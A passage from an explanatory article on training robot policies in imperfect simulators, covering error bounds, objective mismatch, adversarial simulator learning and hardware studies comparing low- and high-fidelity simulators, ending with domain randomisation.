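In the overlapping part, the simulator and reality pay the same. In the rest, the worst that can happen is that one pays 1 and the other pays 0. Adding this up over all steps gives Lobel and Parr's bound:

Δ ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−ε))

For the machine, the new bound comes to exactly 49.75. Because an actual case reaches the bound, no tighter bound is possible without knowing more about the simulator than ε. The full version also covers errors in the rewards. The old and new bounds nearly agree when ε is much smaller than 1−γ. At ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, for example, the old bound is 0.99 and the new one is 0.98.

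Lobel and Parr also explain the formula intuitively. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance that the task ends at each step. The faulty simulator adds another chance of about 1%, so it behaves like a correct simulator with a horizon of 50 steps instead of 100.

### From wrong values to wrong choices

If a simulator underestimates the value of every policy by the same amount, the best policy still ranks first. But if it underestimates a good policy and overestimates a bad one, the bad one can rank higher. If each value can be off by at most Δ, the policy that looks best in the simulator can be worse in reality than the truly best policy by at most 2Δ, because the simulator can underestimate the best policy by Δ and overestimate the chosen one by Δ.

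Suppose there is also a useless machine that never pays anything. The simulator gives the good machine a 1.1% chance per step of breaking down forever, and the useless one a 1.1% chance per step of starting to pay 1 forever. This makes the good machine's simulated value 47.9 and the useless one's 52.1. A policy trained in this simulator picks the useless machine and earns 0 instead of 100, although no prediction about the next step was off by more than 1.1%. With an error of exactly 1%, the good machine's simulated value would still have been slightly higher. In this example, the choice flips once the simulator makes slightly more than one mistake per horizon.

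Most simulators do better than this, since the lemma covers the worst possible arrangement of errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, derive an exact formula for the gap by following the equation above forward in time:

V − V̂ = average over real runs of [ γe₀ + γ²e₁ + γ³e₂ + … ]

Here eₜ is the simulator's error at step t, measured in value as the real average of V̂(s′) minus the simulated average. An error in a state the policy never visits contributes nothing. Confusing two outcomes of equal value also contributes nothing, which is why a value-equivalent model can be wrong about so much. Errors in opposite directions can cancel.

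Total variation is an especially harsh measure for physics. A simulator that always puts the box half a millimetre from where it really stops has a total variation of 1, the largest possible, because the predicted and real positions never coincide. Dann and colleagues therefore prefer the *Wasserstein distance* for continuous motion, which also accounts for how far probability has to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If the simulated value changes by at most L per centimetre, and each prediction is off by d centimetres, the gap is at most γLd/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, L = 0.1 and d = 0.5, that is about 5 out of 100. But near the edge of the table, where the box may fall off, L is so large that the bound is useless again.

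### Why training makes the errors worse

The lemma needs a limit on the error in every state, which nobody can check for a complicated simulator, but engineers can measure the average error on data they have collected. Luo and colleagues give a second version of the lemma for this case, with an extra term for how far the new policy's actions differ from those of the policy that collected the data. The point of training is to find a policy that acts differently from the old one, but with γ = 0.99 this term grows very quickly as the two policies diverge. If the old policy pushes left half the time, and the new one does so more than about 50.25% of the time, the bound already exceeds the largest possible return.

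Choosing the policy with the highest simulated value can by itself make that policy look better than it is. Suppose a thousand policies are all worth 50, and the simulator's estimates have independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will typically be about 66, and all of the extra 16 is error.

Training also pushes the policy toward the states where the simulated rewards are highest, and some of those rewards are high only because the simulator is wrong. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that training may lead a policy to the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model fails. It also notes that a very inaccurate model can be harmless if its errors lie in states the policy never reaches. The same applies when the simulator is wrong about how people react instead of how boxes slide.

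Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI documented a case of this in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, with boxes and ramps that the agents could move or lock in place. The hiders learned to build shelters. The seekers then learned to climb a ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, which the researchers called surfing. This worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed that even when they weren't standing on the floor. A person standing on a box and holding on to it can't drag it, because there is nothing to push against. The flaw was in the simplified walking, not the contact calculations, and it did no harm until the seekers could gain by exploiting it.

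Simulator errors are harder to notice when they make an option look worse than it is. Training steers the policy away from a good route that looks bad in simulation, so real tests of the policy never reveal the mistake. An error that makes a route look too good shows up when the policy takes that route in reality and fails. Luo and colleagues describe a 2002 algorithm, R-MAX, that is built on this asymmetry. It assumes that any action it has rarely tried earns the maximum reward, so the policy tries the action and the real outcome corrects the model.

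### Accuracy and control

If the harm an error does depends so much on where it occurs, a simulator's average accuracy may be a poor predictor of how well the policies it produces perform. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) tested this on two standard tasks. In cart-pole, a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. In half-cheetah, a flat two-legged body learns to run. Both tasks are simulations, which stood in for reality.

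They trained neural networks to predict the next state, 1,000 of them for cart-pole and 2,400 for half-cheetah. A planner then used each network to choose actions, by trying out sequences of actions in the network and picking the most rewarding. For every network they recorded the average reward over ten attempts, along with its *log-likelihood*, which is high when the network gave high probability to what actually happened next. If accuracy were all that mattered, the two numbers would rise together, with a correlation near 1. The correlation depended heavily on which data they used to measure accuracy:

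| Data used to measure accuracy | Cart-pole | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by an expert controller | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs from the planner's own training | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from across the whole range of states | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Even the strongest of these correlations, 0.59, means that accuracy accounts for only about a third of the variation in reward. For cart-pole, accuracy mattered more when Lambert and colleagues measured it near the states that a good controller visits, as the theory predicts. But expert data gave the lowest correlation for half-cheetah. They link the odd shape of that result to early attempts in which the body got into a position it couldn't recover from.

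Lambert and colleagues also followed single networks through training. On cart-pole data from across the whole range of states, the reward peaked at a very different time from the accuracy, and it later fell while the accuracy was still slowly improving. In another test, they started with a network whose reward was 176 and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward dropped to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that an accurate model can be bad for control, but they searched for that model on purpose, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

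According to *mbrl mismatch*, the website that accompanies the paper, measuring the accuracy of predictions along whole runs, instead of on shuffled single steps, raised the correlation only slightly for cart-pole. Giving extra weight to data near the best trajectory helped more, letting the planner learn from fewer examples. But this requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Performance also got worse when the data was too close to that trajectory, because the network was then unreliable as soon as the cart strayed from it.

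The 2020 experiments used small networks on two simple tasks. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) found 46 papers that proposed remedies. Value equivalence was the most common approach. Others corrected for the difference between the training data and the states the policy visits, treated learning the model and the policy as a single inference problem, or used the return to adjust the model through the planning calculation. The survey also mentions work that found diminishing benefits from making a model more accurate, so the weak correlation isn't limited to the 2020 experiments.

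Eysenbach and colleagues' remedy penalizes the policy for exploiting the model's errors. They train it on a modified reward that includes log(p/q), where p is the probability of a transition in reality and q its probability in the model. A transition four times as likely in the model as in reality reduces the reward by log 4, or about 1.4. They prove that the return under this modified reward never exceeds the logarithm of the real return, so a high modified return in the model guarantees a decent return in reality. Because p is unknown, a second network has to estimate the ratio by learning to tell real transitions from simulated ones, and the guarantee holds only if that network is perfect.

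### Training a simulator against its own exploiters

Dann and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May 2026, change what the simulator is trained to do. They want the simulator M̂ that minimises

the largest value of | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) | for any policy π

where M is the real environment and V_π is the expected return of π. This amounts to a game in which one player looks for the policy that the simulator misjudges most, and the other repairs the simulator.

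Searching through all policies directly is hopeless, but an ordinary learning algorithm can look for a policy that collects as much simulator error as possible, with the one-step error as its reward. This works because the total error in the exact formula for the gap is a discounted sum of one-step errors along real runs, the same form as a return. Dann and colleagues prove that the worst gap for any policy is at most γL times the best return in this error-collecting task. They call this a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper limit, so the true gap can be smaller. For example, a badly simulated lamp in the background would add to the collected error even if it made no difference to any policy's value.

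A network called a critic learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, and a policy collects data where the critic finds the biggest differences. The simulator trains on the new data, and the cycle repeats. In a small demonstration, an agent had to cross a room through a narrow gap with a strong downward wind. The first simulator, trained on random data, did not reproduce the wind. The critic found the biggest differences at the gap, so most of the data in the next rounds came from there, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

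They then tested prediction on five control tasks whose initial data contained few of the difficult moments, such as impacts and joint limits. In those moments, a network trained in the standard way made errors 1.55 to 2.2 times as large as the new method's. On the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the difficult regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. The method is meant to accept a higher average error in return for a lower error in the difficult regions. However, the comparison gave it an advantage, because it collected more data while the standard network had only the initial data.

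In the most relevant test, each method had a million steps in the real environment to build a simulator, and a new policy then trained only in that simulator. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible real return on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's simulators failed on three. The baseline collected data by pursuing reward and trained its simulator to maximize likelihood. Since the methods differed in both how they gathered data and how they trained the simulator, the result can't show which difference mattered, though Dann and colleagues credit the data.

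The "real" environment in that test was itself a MuJoCo simulation. The method has to be free to choose which actions to try in the real environment, and on a physical robot, trying those where the simulator is most wrong may well cause collisions. A million real steps is also as much practice as each box-pushing policy needed for its entire training, so the method would reduce the amount of real practice only if the finished simulator were then used to train many policies.

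Dann and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why likelihood is the wrong target. Suppose a coin lands heads 25% of the time on nine days out of ten, and 75% of the time on the tenth. Training for likelihood leads to the mean, 30%, which is off by 9 percentage points on average. Always guessing 25% is off by only 5. They show that, in a sequence of cases built this way, the excess error from likelihood training shrinks with the number of rounds T as 1/T^(1/4), while training directly on total variation achieves 1/√T. Halving the excess error therefore takes sixteen times as many rounds with likelihood training, but only four times as many with total variation. Likelihood training has this disadvantage only when the data distribution keeps changing, as it does when policies keep changing.

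### Cheap errors or expensive accuracy

Someone with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a lot of practice in a crude simulator and a little practice in a detailed one. A toy model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a policy's shortfall from the best possible real return, as a fraction of that return, is

error = 1/√n + b

where n is the number of simulated steps and b is the simulator's bias, the part of the error that more practice can't remove. The first term is borrowed from statistics, where the error of an average over n independent samples shrinks in this way.

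A cheap simulator costs 1 unit per step and has a bias of 0.05. A detailed one costs 1,000 units per step and has a bias of 0.01. With a budget of C units, the cheap simulator runs for C steps and the detailed one for C/1,000:

| Budget C | Error with the cheap simulator | Error with the detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.326 |
| 100,000 | 0.053 | 0.110 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.051 | 0.042 |
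| 100,000,000 | 0.050 | 0.013 |

The two errors are equal when (√1,000 − 1)/√C = 0.04, so C is about 590,000. Below that budget the simplified simulator gives the smaller error, by a wide margin at the smallest budgets, because a policy learns very little from ten or a hundred steps of perfect physics. Above it, the simplified simulator barely improves, and raising the budget from a million to a hundred million reduces its error by only about 0.001.

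The crossover is sensitive to both the detailed simulator's compute and the difference in bias. Cutting the compute from 1,000 to 100 with a better algorithm would lower the crossover to about 51,000. Reducing the difference in bias from 0.04 to 0.02 would raise it to about 2.3 million.

All these figures are invented, and real training rarely follows such a tidy curve. Successive steps in a simulation resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent samples. Some tasks stay unsolved for a long time and then improve suddenly. Engineers also seldom know b before they test the policy in reality. The model's most serious flaw is that it treats b as a constant. If a policy learns to exploit more of the simulator's flaws as training continues, the bias grows with n, and further practice in the simpler simulator may eventually make the policy worse. The model also assumes that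 the whole budget goes to one simulator, whereas a policy could learn the basics in the simpler one and finish in the detailed one.

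## Experiments that train on simulators of different fidelity

No theorem gives the size of the bias b for a particular robot, so someone has to measure it by training policies in several simulators that differ in a known way, then running them all on the same hardware. Hardware trials are slow, so few people have done this, and those who have disagree about whether more detail helps.

### Drag on an underwater vehicle

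Roche, Van Mooy and colleagues (2026), in *CORL-AUV*, trained policies for a 26 kg underwater vehicle with six thrusters, using three different models of drag. Drag is the force and torque that the water exerts on the vehicle as it moves, and it accounts for much of the difficulty in simulating such a vehicle.

The crudest model, from MuJoCo, replaces the vehicle with a box of equivalent inertia and computes the drag on the box. It needs no measurements. The next model uses *system identification*, which means fitting a simulator's parameters to recordings of the real machine. Its drag coefficients were fitted to 89 runs in which the vehicle got up to speed along one axis, cut its thrusters, and coasted. Both models treat each direction of motion separately, so moving forward produces only a backward force. But when water flows past an irregular hull at an angle, it also pushes the hull sideways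 and turns it.

The most detailed model came from computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which solves the equations of flow for the water around the hull. Each calculation takes about 100 seconds, and training needs millions of drag values. So Roche and colleagues ran CFD in advance for about 273,000 velocities and trained two small neural networks to reproduce the results, one for straight-line motion and one for rotation. The simulator adds their outputs. This fast approximation, called a *surrogate model*, produces a drag value 700,000 times faster than CFD. With 10,000 simulated vehicles running in parallel, training a policy took 15 minutes or less.

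To compare the three models, the researchers ran another 9,125 CFD calculations in which the vehicle moved and rotated at once. The average error in the force was 8.3 newtons for the surrogate, 18.5 for the box and 27.2 for system identification. The comparison favours the surrogate, which learned from CFD, because the errors are measured against CFD. It also puts system identification at a disadvantage, because that model was fitted to a coasting vehicle, which moves slowly most of the time. At speeds up to about 0.43 metres per second, system identification was more accurate than the box. Its formula makes drag proportional to speed, whereas drag on a real hull usually rises faster than that.

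They then ran the policies in a bay in the US Virgin Islands with no further training (*zero-shot transfer*). Each policy steered the vehicle five times around three sides of a square, which gave 15 segments of 4 metres. The surrogate-trained policy had a median tracking error 19% lower than the box-trained policy. It also used 31% less control effort, a measure of how hard the thrusters worked, and was 11% faster. A small current ran nearly parallel to two of the sides and biased the measurements somewhat.

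### An extra 0.907 kilograms

The difference was much larger in a tank. Roche and colleagues first trained policies with three versions of the reward, and the surrogate-trained policies reached the most waypoints under all three. They picked the best reward for each drag model and trained again with domain randomisation, this time varying the vehicle's volume and balance enough to cover a heavier load. Then they fixed 0.907 kg (two pounds) to the stern. The surrogate-trained policy reached all 15 waypoints in five runs, while the other two policies reached none.

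The simulated scores predicted only one of these failures. When Roche and colleagues added the randomisation, the box-trained policy lost nearly half its simulated reward, so poor performance in the water was to be expected. The system-identification policy kept almost all of its reward, and anyone who trusted the simulation would have expected it to work.

This is good evidence that drag matters for this vehicle, but it is less clear how far the result generalizes. The experiment used one vehicle and five runs per policy, and the test with the weight used only one newly trained policy per drag model. Five runs of the same network are weak evidence about whether a second network, trained the same way, would also have succeeded. System identification might have worked if the fit had included faster runs. Roche and colleagues suspect that the sideways and turning forces made the difference,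 but the surrogate was also more accurate overall, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of those forces.

They also conclude that domain randomisation may not make up for a wrong drag model. That is true of the randomisation they used, which varied the volume and balance but not the drag. A policy trained with drag both 20% too high and 20% too low might have coped with the weight, but nobody tested this.

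### Images, geometry and physics for a robot arm

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, had far more data, from over 10,000 real attempts. They used a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. It learned five tasks from 100 simulated demonstrations each and no real ones: clicking a bell, putting a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles. They then tested it on a real robot while changing the background, the lighting, the objects and the clutter on the table. They ran 1,560 real attempts for each version of the training data.

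When the simulated scene never varied, the model succeeded in only 7% of real attempts, averaged over the five tasks. Varying the scene from one demonstration to the next helped, but the amount depended on what varied:

| What varied in training | Average real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Clutter on the table | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
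| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Moving the table by up to 3 cm and moving the camera by up to 1 cm each improved the policy more than using a library of 11,000 textures. Moving the camera at every simulation step, instead of once per demonstration, added another 3 to 8 percentage points.

All of that concerns variety. To test fidelity, Jin and colleagues kept all five kinds of variation and degraded either the images or the physics. For the worst images they switched off ray tracing, which follows simulated light as it bounces around the scene. The medium setting used ray tracing with 4 light samples per pixel, and the best used 32, longer light paths and a step that removes noise. For the physics they made the world absurd. Gravity fell from 9.81 to 0.05 metres per second squared, friction fell from 0.5 to 0.001, and objects became slightly bouncy. These are the real success rates:

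| Task | Best images, normal physics | Medium images | Worst images | Best images, absurd physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click bell | 50% | 46% | 13% | 40% |
| Place cup | 41% | 23% | 15% | 36% |
| Hit block with hammer | 12% | 8% | 0% | 3% |
| Stack bowls | 63% | 55% | 42% | 59% |
| Pick up two bottles | 24% | 19% | 6% | 12% |
| Average | 38% | 30% | 15% | 30% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that image quality matters more than physics, and in every task the worst images hurt performance more than making objects nearly weightless and frictionless did. They also say that raising image quality beyond the medium setting brings only marginal gains. Their counts don't really support this second claim, since success on the cup task rose from 23% to 41% beyond that setting.

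A robot can learn to stack bowls from a simulation with almost no gravity, probably because the model learns to copy demonstrated movements. It reproduces them as a series of target joint angles, and the real arm's motors supply whatever force is needed to reach those angles. If the demonstrated path is right, the weight of a bowl matters little. The hammer and bottle tasks need a firm grip, and on those the unrealistic physics cut the number of successes by at least half.

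Jin and colleagues also trained a version of the model by trial and error in the simulator, which raised its average real-world success rate from 5.6% to 33.4% even in a scene that never varied. They didn't repeat the physics test with this kind of training. A policy that has to discover for itself how to lift things would probably do much worse after learning in near-weightlessness.

### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

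Tuning a simulator to match a real workspace precisely is impractical, as *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) points out, so engineers want to know which mismatch to fix first. When policies train on a mix of real and simulated demonstrations, most of the evidence favors fixing the physics first. Wei and colleagues found this in their block-pushing experiment, which gave every policy 200 simulated attempts. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) calls the physics gap much harder than the visual gap, though it is summarizing earlier work. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also cites cases in which simulated data improved real policies despite limited visual fidelity.

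Accurate physics can also matter a great deal when policies train only on simulated data. *High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning* (2025) used a language model that can read images to estimate the physical properties of objects. Replacing those estimates with implausible default values cut real-world success from 85% to 51% at wiping a surface and from 69% to 54% at moving a soft object. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a grasping experiment that fitted simulators to less than four minutes of real data. Eight of ten policies trained in the best-matching simulator managed the real grasp, while none trained in the worst-matching one did.

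Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Out and Getting Back*, noticed that Wei and colleagues and Jin and colleagues had ranked images and physics in opposite orders. In their task, a robot hand picks objects off a moving conveyor belt and sorts them by colour. They trained policies on 100 real demonstrations plus about 1,500 simulated ones, and independently varied two properties of the simulated ones. The first was whether the simulator was calibrated. The calibrated simulator used camera geometry, object masses and motor responses measured on the real system, while the uncalibrated one assumed ideal cameras and used tape-measure readings and nominal values. The second was whether the simulated arm moved like a person, with motions adapted from human demonstrations, or followed a path from a planning program.

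Policies trained on real demonstrations alone succeeded 52% of the time. Adding uncalibrated simulation with planned motion raised this to only 58%, while adding calibrated simulation with human-like motion raised it to 86%. On average, calibration raised success by 18 percentage points and human-like motion by 10. Each policy had only 50 real attempts, and many of the error ranges overlap, so Liu and colleagues call these results trends. Their calibration also changed the images and the physics together, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

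Liu and colleagues' observations of single runs may be more useful than their averages. In one run, the robot approached an object the way a person would, missed it, and then accelerated along the belt to catch it, in the quick, direct style of the planning program. The team had discarded failed human demonstrations, so the real data contained few such recoveries. They think that a policy imitates real demonstrations where it has them and falls back on simulated behaviour elsewhere, and that only the fallback needs an accurate simulator. If so, the same simulator error could be harmless with plenty of real data but ruinous with none. They caution that selected runs illustrate this idea but don't prove it.

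### A robot that teleports

The best-known result on the other side comes from *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022). Their robots had to walk to a given point in an unfamiliar building, using a depth camera to avoid furniture. A policy chose a speed and direction once per second, and the simulator moved the robot in one of two ways. The detailed way simulated every leg joint and footfall, 240 times per second. The simple way, which Truong and colleagues call teleporting, worked out where the robot would be a second later and put it there unless something was in the way.

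On a real Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, the policies that had learned by teleporting reached the goal in all 15 attempts. Policies trained with detailed physics reached it in 40% of attempts if trained on one simulation platform and about 67% if trained on another. The 40% group also needed an average of 108 commands per trip, against 26 for the teleporting group, and came within 20 cm of an obstacle 41 times, against 3. The attempts weren't independent, since each group consisted of three policies tested on the same five routes through one lobby, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

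Truong and colleagues give two explanations. Teleporting is fast, so policies trained with it got about 500 million steps of practice in three days, while the others got 50 million in seven. The policies trained with detailed physics also seem to have learned the quirks of their simulator. One set succeeded in 49.8% of attempts on the platform it was trained on and 22.3% on the other, even though both platforms run the same physics engine.

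Boston Dynamics doesn't publish the program that moves Spot's legs, so Truong and colleagues had to train in the detailed simulator with a different leg controller, which tracked commands rather poorly on some of the robots. What mattered for the result was how the robot responds to a command to walk forward, and teleporting may well have simulated that more faithfully, because the real Spot goes more or less where it is told. "Lower fidelity" in the paper's subtitle means less detail, not necessarily less accuracy.

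They then made teleporting a little more realistic by measuring the difference between commanded and actual speed 6,000 times on the real robot and adding random errors of that size. The policies still succeeded every time, and path efficiency rose from about 83% to as much as 89%. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (2026) cites work on autonomous driving in which a more abstract description also helped transfer.

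### A fish in a crude ocean

The underwater vehicle needed a detailed model of the water, but Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, argued almost the reverse for a soft robotic fish with one motor. Their simulator computes the force of the water from the fish's velocity at that instant and ignores the wake, although real fish get much of their thrust from swirling water. In this model, thrust depends on

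(A × 2πf)²

where A is the size of the tail stroke and f its frequency. Halving the stroke and doubling the frequency leaves the thrust unchanged. A policy with direct control of the motor settles on a tiny, very fast flutter, which the simulator rewards and nobody had ever compared with real water.

Maloney and colleagues restricted how the fish could move instead of simulating the water more accurately. Their policy sets the size, frequency and direction of a rhythmic stroke, and a separate program turns those settings into motor commands. The program caps the frequency at the highest value for which they had fitted the simulator to recordings of the real fish. This prevents the flutter, so the simulator only has to be accurate for strokes that the fish can make.

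In an outdoor pool, with no further training, the fish got within 5 cm of 11 out of 22 stationary targets, and of 5 out of 8 when it was disturbed on the way. This shows that a policy can transfer from a crude fluid model. It doesn't show that low fidelity is enough, since the fish missed half the stationary targets and the experiment didn't test a policy trained in a detailed fluid simulation for comparison. Some of the misses may have been due to the simulated motor rather than the fluid model. Maloney and colleagues measured the real motor only afterwards and found that the simulated one had been about 150 times too stiff in holding its position.

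### Ten attempts at goal

In robot soccer, the detailed simulator came out ahead. Labiosa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack*, trained small humanoid robots for a RoboCup division, which they won. They used a simulator called AbstractSim, where each robot is a rectangle and the ball follows simple rules of motion, and a detailed one called SimRobot, with bodies, joints and contact. Training over the whole field in SimRobot would have taken weeks, so they used it only for the area near the goal. To see whether it was worth the trouble, they trained near-goal policies in both and let each try to score:

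| Opponents | Training simulator | Goals on real robots | Goals in SimRobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goalie | AbstractSim | 7 of 10 | 77 of 100 |
| Goalie | SimRobot | 9 of 10 | 62 of 100 |
| Goalie and defender | AbstractSim | 4 of 10 | 62 of 100 |
| Goalie and defender | SimRobot | 9 of 10 | 60 of 100 |

Ten attempts with each policy are too few to support the claim for the goalie alone. If both policies were equally good and scored 16 goals in 20 attempts between them, the goals would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 7 by chance about 58% of the time. Telling a true success rate of 90% from one of 70% with reasonable reliability takes about 60 attempts with each policy.

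The test with a defender is more convincing, because chance would produce a split as uneven as 9 to 4 only about 6% of the time. Together, the two tests give 18 goals out of 20 against 11 out of 20, a gap as large as chance would produce about 3% of the time. So the SimRobot policy probably was better on real robots. Showing that SimRobot generally produces better policies would take several training runs in each simulator, not just more attempts with these two policies.

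With only a goalie to beat, the AbstractSim policy did better inside SimRobot than the policy trained there, and with 100 attempts each that difference is unlikely to be luck. With a defender there was no real difference. Choosing by simulated scores would therefore have favored the AbstractSim policy, which did worse on the field. Labiosa and colleagues noticed that the SimRobot policy had learned to shuffle sideways and bump the ball in, which was quicker than kicking it. That technique depends on how a robot's feet push the ball, which AbstractSim doesn't model because it represents robots as rectangles.

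### Why the results conflict

These experiments look less contradictory once we ask what each simpler simulator left out, and what happened to it on the real machine.

In some cases, a separate controller handled the physics that the simulator left out. Truong and colleagues could ignore Spot's legs because Boston Dynamics' controller already handled walking, and the policy only had to choose where to go. Jin and colleagues' model could ignore most of gravity because the arm's motors hold the joints at the commanded positions. The underwater vehicle had no such controller. Its policy commanded the thrusters directly, so every error in the simulated drag affected the steering. The fish falls in between, because its stroke generator doesn't correct for inaccurate physics but does keep the policy away from conditions where the physics is least accurate.

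The physics a simulator needs also depends on the task. Clicking a bell takes a touch in the right place, so a policy can learn it from images and geometry. Wiping requires steady pressure and friction throughout. In soccer, a robot near the goal mostly has to handle contact with the ball, while at midfield it mainly has to choose a direction. Labiosa and colleagues used this difference to divide the work between their two simulators. Even on the same robot, the same physics can determine success at one task and be irrelevant to another, as Jin and colleagues found with the hammer and the bowls.

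The experiments also differed in whether speed or accuracy was in shorter supply, which is the fixed-budget trade-off from the previous section. Learning to navigate unfamiliar buildings takes hundreds of millions of steps, and simulators with detailed physics were too slow to run that many. Jin and colleagues needed only 100 demonstrations per task, so a slower simulator was only a small disadvantage. Roche and colleagues' surrogate was fast enough for 10,000 vehicles to practise at once, so the detailed model could be more accurate without being much slower.

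| Study | What the simpler simulator lacked | Did another controller handle it? | Did the task depend on it? | Was the detailed simulator too slow? | Better in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche and colleagues | Sideways and turning drag | No | Yes | No, because of the surrogate | Detailed |
| Jin and colleagues (physics) | Normal gravity and friction | Mostly | For the hammer and bottles | No | Detailed |
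| Truong and colleagues | Legs and footfalls | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Simple |
| Labiosa and colleagues | Contact between foot and ball | Only the walking | Yes, near the goal | Not for a small area | Detailed, probably |

This explanation came after the results, and three variables can fit four studies rather easily, but it does make testable predictions. If Spot had to push open a heavy door, teleporting should stop working, because the door pushes back on the legs. Truong and colleagues similarly expect dexterous manipulation and walking itself to need high-fidelity simulators. If the underwater vehicle had a good built-in controller that held any commanded speed, the box model should do nearly as well as the surrogate. The proper test would be to vary all three variables on one machine, which none of these studies did.

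Truong and colleagues' result is also ambiguous. Their detailed simulator was slow and had the wrong leg controller, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from too little training and how much from training with the wrong controller. Training in a fast simulator with the right controller would separate the two causes.

### Paying for detail once

A surrogate can provide such a simulator. Ordinarily, added detail requires more computation at every training step. With a surrogate, the engineer runs the detailed calculations once, and every later step takes little computation.

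Training the underwater vehicle with a surrogate took far fewer CFD calculations than training directly on CFD would have. With 10,000 simulated vehicles and a time step of 0.02 seconds, training uses at least 10,000 drag values per step. Roche and colleagues ran 273,000 CFD calculations to build the surrogate. Used directly in training, those calculations would have covered at most 27 steps, or about half a second of simulated swimming. With the surrogate, they were enough to train every policy, including those for three versions of the reward, the heavier load and the trip to sea.

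In the toy model from the previous section, suppose that a surrogate takes 100,000 units of the budget to build, then uses the same amount per run as the simple simulator, and has a bias of 0.015. With a budget of a million units, its error is about 0.016, compared with 0.051 for the simple simulator and 0.042 for the detailed one. A budget of 50,000 units is too small to build the surrogate.

Building a surrogate can take a lot of computing. Roche and colleagues say that 10,000 CFD calculations take two days on 48 processors, so at that rate the whole set would take about eight weeks. A vehicle can move in three directions and rotate in three. They ran the calculations for movement and rotation separately and added the results. Covering all combinations of the six at the same density would take about 100 million calculations, or decades of computing. However, adding the results ignores any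 drag that arises only when the vehicle moves and turns at once, which probably causes much of the surrogate's remaining error of 8.3 newtons. Their CFD also described steady flow, so the surrogate, like the fish simulator, doesn't account for wakes left by earlier motion. A vehicle with a different hull needs a new set of calculations.

Another way to ease the trade-off between fidelity and speed is to simulate in detail only what the task needs. *Task-Informed Fidelity Management for Speeding Up Robotics Simulation* (Tallavajhula, Kim and colleagues, 2019) simulated a robot that unloads trucks holding up to 1,007 packages. The simulation ran full physics only for packages near the robot, and included the robot's 45 suction plungers only when it was about to pick something up. This made the simulation up to three times faster, and in two of three test scenes the unloading rate stayed within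 10% of the fully detailed result. With five hours to plan, the faster version found strategies that unloaded packages about 1.5 times as fast as those found with the detailed one. The paper tested these strategies in the fully detailed simulator, not on the real robot, so it doesn't show how well they transfer.

Truong and colleagues' 6,000 speed measurements served much the same purpose as a surrogate and took very few resources. They summarised the legs' whole effect on Spot's response to a command as a few random errors, so the simulator did not have to model the legs. But any such summary is reliable only in the range that the data covers, and training can push a policy outside it. System identification worked poorly for the underwater vehicle for much the same reason, because the data came from slow coasting and the task required more speed. Maloney and colleagues' frequency cap is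 one way to address this problem, and it could work as well with a surrogate as with a crude model of water.

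## Ways to make training in an imperfect simulator transfer

Capping the fish's stroke was one way to work with a simulator that nobody could make accurate. Engineers can also train on many inaccurate simulators at once, correct the simulator with recordings, keep to behaviour it simulates accurately, mix in real data, or use it only to learn how to explore.

### Training on many simulators at once

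In domain randomisation, an engineer chooses a range of values for each simulator setting they are unsure of, such as mass or friction. Each simulated attempt draws new values from those ranges, and one policy trains on all the attempts. The engineer hopes the policy will then handle the real world as it would another variation of the simulator.

Suppose a simulator makes a table either slippery or rough, with equal probability. A gentle push brings the box to the goal on the slippery table but doesn't move it on the rough one. A hard push brings it to the goal on the rough table but knocks it off the slippery one. A medium push sends it slightly past the goal on the slippery table and leaves it slightly short on the rough one. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the medium push earns 0.6 on either table, and the failed pushes earn 0. If the policy gets only one push, the gentle and hard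 pushes each average 0.5, so randomisation teaches it the cautious medium push, even though that isn't the best choice on either table.

With several pushes, the policy can do better by pushing gently first, then hard if the box doesn't move. This takes memory, because a failed gentle push leaves the box where it started, and a policy that receives only the box's current position will keep pushing gently forever. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) treats randomisation as drawing a world at random at the start of each attempt, and stresses in its theory that memory is important.

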